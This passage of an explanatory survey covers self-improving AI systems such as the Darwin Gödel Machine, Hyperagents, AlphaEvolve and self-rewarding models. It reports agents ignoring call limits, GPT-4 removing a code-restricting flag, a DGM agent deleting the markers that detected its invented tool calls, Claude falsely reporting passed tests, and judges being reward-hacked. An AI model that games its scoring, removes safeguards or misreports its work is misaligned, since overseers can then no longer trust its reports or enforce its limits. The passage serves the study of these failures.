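The improver also selected programs that ignored limits on the number of model calls, because these programs scored better when the researchers did not strictly enforce the limits. In 0.42% of 10,000 rewrites in a separate test, GPT-4 removed a flag that restricted what the code could do, sometimes with a comment that this was more efficient. A written warning not to remove the flag made no significant difference.

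### The Darwin Gödel Machine

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) takes its name from the Gödel machine, a theoretical design by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber that rewrites its own code only after proving that the rewrite will help. Such proofs are impossible in practice for programs built on language models, so the 2025 paper replaced the proof with a benchmark test.

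The system, called the DGM, starts with one coding agent, a program that uses a language model to read, write and run code. It keeps an archive of agents and repeats these steps:

1. Choose a parent from the archive, favouring agents that score well and have few children.
2. Have a model read the parent's test logs and propose a new feature.
3. Have the parent add this feature to its own code, which produces a child.
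4. Test the child on coding tasks.
5. Add the child to the archive if it runs and can still edit code.

A child agent may later become a parent, so a better editing tool can help it both solve coding tasks and make the next change to itself. The underlying models, mainly Claude 3.5 Sonnet, stay fixed.

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0% of the tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repair problems, up from 20.0%. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.0% to 38.0% on the 50 tasks used in the search and from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full benchmark. The smaller gain on the full benchmark is consistent with part of the winner's lead being luck.

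The researchers also ran versions with one part removed or changed:

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot, 50 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Complete DGM | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| The starting agent makes every change | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| The best agent is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| No archive, only the latest agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The second row shows a test missing from STOP's comparison, in which a fixed agent writes all the others, as in ADAS. This setup gained 19 points on SWE-bench. Letting improved agents make the changes added another 11 points there and 10 on Polyglot, where 10 points is only five tasks. Self-modification therefore seems to have helped, but ordinary search with a fixed modifier produced more than half of the gain on each benchmark.

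The SWE-bench run provides more direct evidence that the agents became better at making modifications. In that run, 51.3% of the new agents could still edit code, compared with 32.5% when the starting agent made every change.

Some of the improvements transferred to other benchmarks and models. The agent developed on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, a benchmark not used in its development. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it scored 59.5% on SWE-bench, against 19.0% for the starting agent. The agent developed on Polyglot transferred less well between models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it scored 36.8%, only slightly above the starting agent's 35.6%.

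### Deleting the evidence

In a separate run, the researchers used the DGM to stop agents from making up tool calls. In long conversations, Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes wrote that it had run a test and that the test had passed, when it had run nothing. The agent's code added markers to the log of each real tool call. If Claude produced those markers in its own text, the scoring function counted this as a fake tool call.

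One agent reached the maximum score of 2.0 after only two modifications. Against its instructions, it had removed the logging markers that the scoring function used to detect invented tool calls, so Claude could still invent tool calls without being detected. The next best agent left the markers in place and scored 1.67, partly by removing invented tool calls from the output.

The DGM could do this because it was allowed to edit some of the code that measured its performance. The researchers had hidden the scoring function from the agents, and report that gaming was more frequent when it was visible. A prompt optimiser has less opportunity because it can't edit the logging code. It can still break something the metric relies on, as Wahi's code-rating loop did when it deleted the rubric and the software filled in default ratings.

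### Changing how the changes are made

The DGM's agents rewrite their own code, but a fixed procedure uses the logs to choose what they work on. Liu and van der Schaar argue in *Truly Self-Improving Agents Require Intrinsic Metacognitive Learning* (2025) that existing self-improving agents mostly depend on fixed loops of this kind. The DGM also assumes that an agent which solves its test tasks better will modify itself better. This is plausible for coding tasks, but being good at judging research papers doesn't help an agent edit Python.

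Its successor, *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), addresses both points. It combines two agents in a single program, called a *hyperagent*. The task agent does the work, and the meta agent rewrites both the task agent and itself. The meta agent can read the whole archive and past results, and can change any part of the program, including its own instructions and how it decides what to change. The archive and the choice of parents work much as in the DGM.

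Each method ran five times, and these are the median test scores:

| Version | Paper review | Designing robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.000 | 0.060 |
| Hyperagents | 0.710 | 0.372 |
| The starting meta agent makes every change | 0.000 | 0.213 |
| No archive | 0.000 | 0.116 |
| DGM adapted to these tasks by hand | 0.590 | 0.348 |

In paper review, the agent predicts whether a conference accepted a research paper. The starting agent scored zero because its answers were in the wrong format. Figures in the system's notes imply that about half of the papers were accepted, so guessing in the correct format would score around 0.5. The fixed meta agent's score of 0.000 therefore means that most of its runs never reliably produced correctly formatted answers, and the 71-point difference is weak evidence of how well hyperagents learned to review.

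The robot task gives a better comparison. The agent writes a reward function that trains a simulated four-legged robot to raise its body as high as possible. Hyperagents scored 0.372 and the version with a fixed meta agent scored 0.213, a statistically significant difference. Hyperagents' lead over the hand-adapted DGM was not significant on either task. On Polyglot, hyperagents improved from 8.4% to 26.7%, about the same gain as the DGM, so the extra freedom brought no clear advantage in coding.

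Zhang, Zhao and colleagues also tested whether the meta agent had learned anything general. They moved hyperagents from paper review and robotics to a new task, grading solutions to olympiad maths problems. They then fixed the meta agent and let it improve the task agent for 50 rounds:

| Transferred from the earlier runs | Median gain in test score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.000 |
| Task agent only | 0.100 |
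| Meta agent only | 0.620 |
| Both | 0.630 |

This is good evidence that the system had become better at making improvements. The transferred meta agents had added a log of scores and a memory of what earlier versions had tried, which are useful for any task. These are also fairly ordinary tools, and Meta-Harness gives its proposer similar records from the start. The transferred agents' advantage shrank when every version could keep modifying itself. After 200 rounds, transferred hyperagents scored 0.640 and new ones scored 0.610, which is not a significant difference.

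People still fixed the tasks, the scoring and, in the main experiments, the rule for choosing parents. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues say that their results do not establish self-accelerating improvement. They kept the test tasks away from the agents, but acknowledge that the agents could still game the training score.

STOP, the DGM and hyperagents all changed their own code, and all depended on a metric that people supplied. STOP used accuracy on a puzzle, the DGM used mostly software tests, and the metrics for hyperagents included agreement with past decisions by conference reviewers. If those decisions were biased, a hyperagent that predicted them better would reproduce the bias, and its ability to rewrite its own code would not help it detect this.

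The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes another way to search for good improvers. The Huxley-Gödel Machine chooses parent agents based on the performance of all their descendants, so an agent with a mediocre score can be a good parent if its descendants are excellent. Someone still has to supply the benchmark on which the descendants are scored.

### An indirect loop through faster training

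AlphaEvolve, a system from Google DeepMind, can affect later versions of itself without editing its own code. Gemini models propose changes to a program, a scoring function written by people tests the results, and the best programs become starting points for further changes (Novikov, Vũ et al., *AlphaEvolve*, 2025).

One of the programs AlphaEvolve improved was part of the code for training Gemini. It had to choose how to split large matrix multiplications into pieces that suit Google's chips. Speed is easy to measure, and software can check that the result is still correct. The method it found made this operation 23% faster on average, which cut Gemini's total training time by 1%.

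Later Gemini models can power later versions of AlphaEvolve, but this loop is slow and weak. Training a model takes months, and cutting that time by 1% does not by itself make the model better at proposing code. People also decide whether to use the faster code, what to do with the saved computing time and when to put a new model into AlphaEvolve.

### When the model judges its own work

In all the systems above, a person could in principle read the scoring code and know what the search was rewarding. In two other methods, a model uses its own judgement to decide which changes to keep.

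*Self-Supervised Prompt Optimization* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), or SPO, needs no labels. It runs the current prompt and a rewritten one on the same few questions, and a model picks the better set of outputs. The winning prompt goes into the next round. The researchers report results comparable to or better than those of methods that use labels, at 1.1% to 5.6% of the cost and with as few as three questions. They measured accuracy against known benchmark answers that the search had not used, so the final scores did not rely on the model's judgement.

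SPO changes only the prompt. The judge keeps the same weights and instructions throughout, so SPO is closer to an ordinary DSPy search with a model judge than to a system that rewrites its own metric. It is attractive for a team without labels, but three questions are unlikely to include the rare cases that matter most to the support desk.

*Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024) goes further, because the model that does the judging also changes. The researchers started with Llama 2 70B and trained it on a small set of human examples of answering and judging. Then they repeated these steps:

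1. A separate model that stays fixed, Llama 2-Chat 70B, writes new questions.
2. The model in training writes several answers to each question and scores them against a five-point rubric.
3. The highest- and lowest-scoring answers to each question form a pair.
4. Training makes the model more likely to write answers like the better one in each pair.

The new model then writes and judges the next set of answers. People wrote the rubric and chose the training algorithm, and neither changes. But the rubric's effect depends on how the model applies it, and that can change in every round.

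On AlpacaEval 2.0, a test in which GPT-4 compares answers with those of GPT-4 Turbo, the model's win rate rose from 9.9% after the first round of training to 15.4% after the second and 20.4% after the third. The model's judgements also agreed slightly more often with human rankings, up from 78.7% to 81.7% of pairs. This second check is more important because it compares the model's judgements with people's, but the rise is only three points over just two further rounds of training.

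The AlpacaEval result is harder to interpret because the average answer more than doubled in length over the same rounds, and model judges often give long answers higher scores. The training did not use GPT-4, which judged the answers, but GPT-4 may score the same kinds of answers highly as Llama does. The model's score on GSM8K, which has fixed answers, did not rise over these rounds.

*LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) later reported a bias that matters for both methods. Models tend to score their own text above other text that people consider equally good. This bias may do little harm within SPO, where the same model writes both sets of outputs, so both might get the same bonus. It would matter more if a team used the judge to compare two different task models.

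A judge that favours some answers from the same model over others is a greater problem. In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) had one language model revise essays and another instance of a model score them. Over repeated revisions, the scores diverged from human judgement. The first model learned which revisions scored well from the feedback in the conversation, without being trained to exploit the judge.

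If the support desk used a self-judging loop, it could have the same problem with replies that quote the policy. A judge that scores quotations highly would select prompts that produce more of them. In a self-rewarding system, the model would also train on those replies and then judge the next batch, so this preference could grow. This is a form of the evaluator–policy co-adaptation that Wahi describes.

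*Harness-Aware Self-Evolving* (2026) gives a model access to another part of the measure. Its method, HASE, trains a single model to solve tasks and edit the harness around itself. The paper also studies repairs to the *evaluation harness*, the code that tests the results. Such repairs could be valuable because scoring code often fails to read a correct answer. But a repair can look the same as a hack if only the score is checked, since both can turn a fail into a pass. Someone needs to test the repaired code on answers whose correct verdicts are already known.

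### The systems side by side

| System | What it may change | Does a change reach the component that makes later changes? | Who supplies the measure? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DSPy optimisation | Prompts, sometimes weights | No | People |
| ADAS | An agent's code | No, the meta agent is fixed | People |
| Meta-Harness | The code around a model | No, the proposer is fixed | People |
| Weight-space programming | Another model's weights | No | People |
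| STOP | The improver's code | Yes | People |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | The coding agent's own code | Yes, but a fixed procedure proposes what to change | People |
| Hyperagents | The code for the task and for making changes | Yes | People |
| AlphaEvolve | Programs, including some used to train models | Indirectly, through later models | People |
| SPO | A prompt | No | A fixed model judge |
| Self-Rewarding Language Models | The model's weights | Partly, because the model writes and judges the answers it next trains on | The changing model, with a rubric from people |

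"People" in the last column includes a benchmark or model judge that people have chosen and that stays fixed during the search. A DSPy developer who uses a model judge without labels is therefore in much the same position as an SPO user, except that the developer has usually written the judge's criteria for the task and may have compared its judgements with human ones.

How much a system may change does not reliably predict the other two answers. Weight-space programming can alter any number in a model, but Astra is no better at editing afterwards. STOP changes only one short program, which then makes the next change.

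### What AI does at two laboratories

AI companies also use their models to help build new ones. If a new model is better, the company can use it in the next round of research, so this process does change a component that makes later changes. The loop depends on many people, who choose projects, check results and decide what to train.

In "Research acceleration" (September 2026), OpenAI says that by its own measurements it has reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still direct the system and set the research priorities. "OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI" (Help Net Security, September 2026) reports that over half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours still needed a person to intervene. OpenAI aims to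 have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic says that its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development work as of August, up from under 1% in February. This work is done under human supervision, and the figure doesn't measure how much faster the research goes or how much better the resulting models are.

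Both sets of figures are self-reported, and Anthropic notes that it used its own models to rate the work, so the 26% depends partly on a model's judgement. If Claude overstates its own role, the true share is lower, and if the degree of overstatement changed between February and August, part of the rise could come from the ratings. People could test this by rating a sample of the same work from both months without seeing Claude's ratings.
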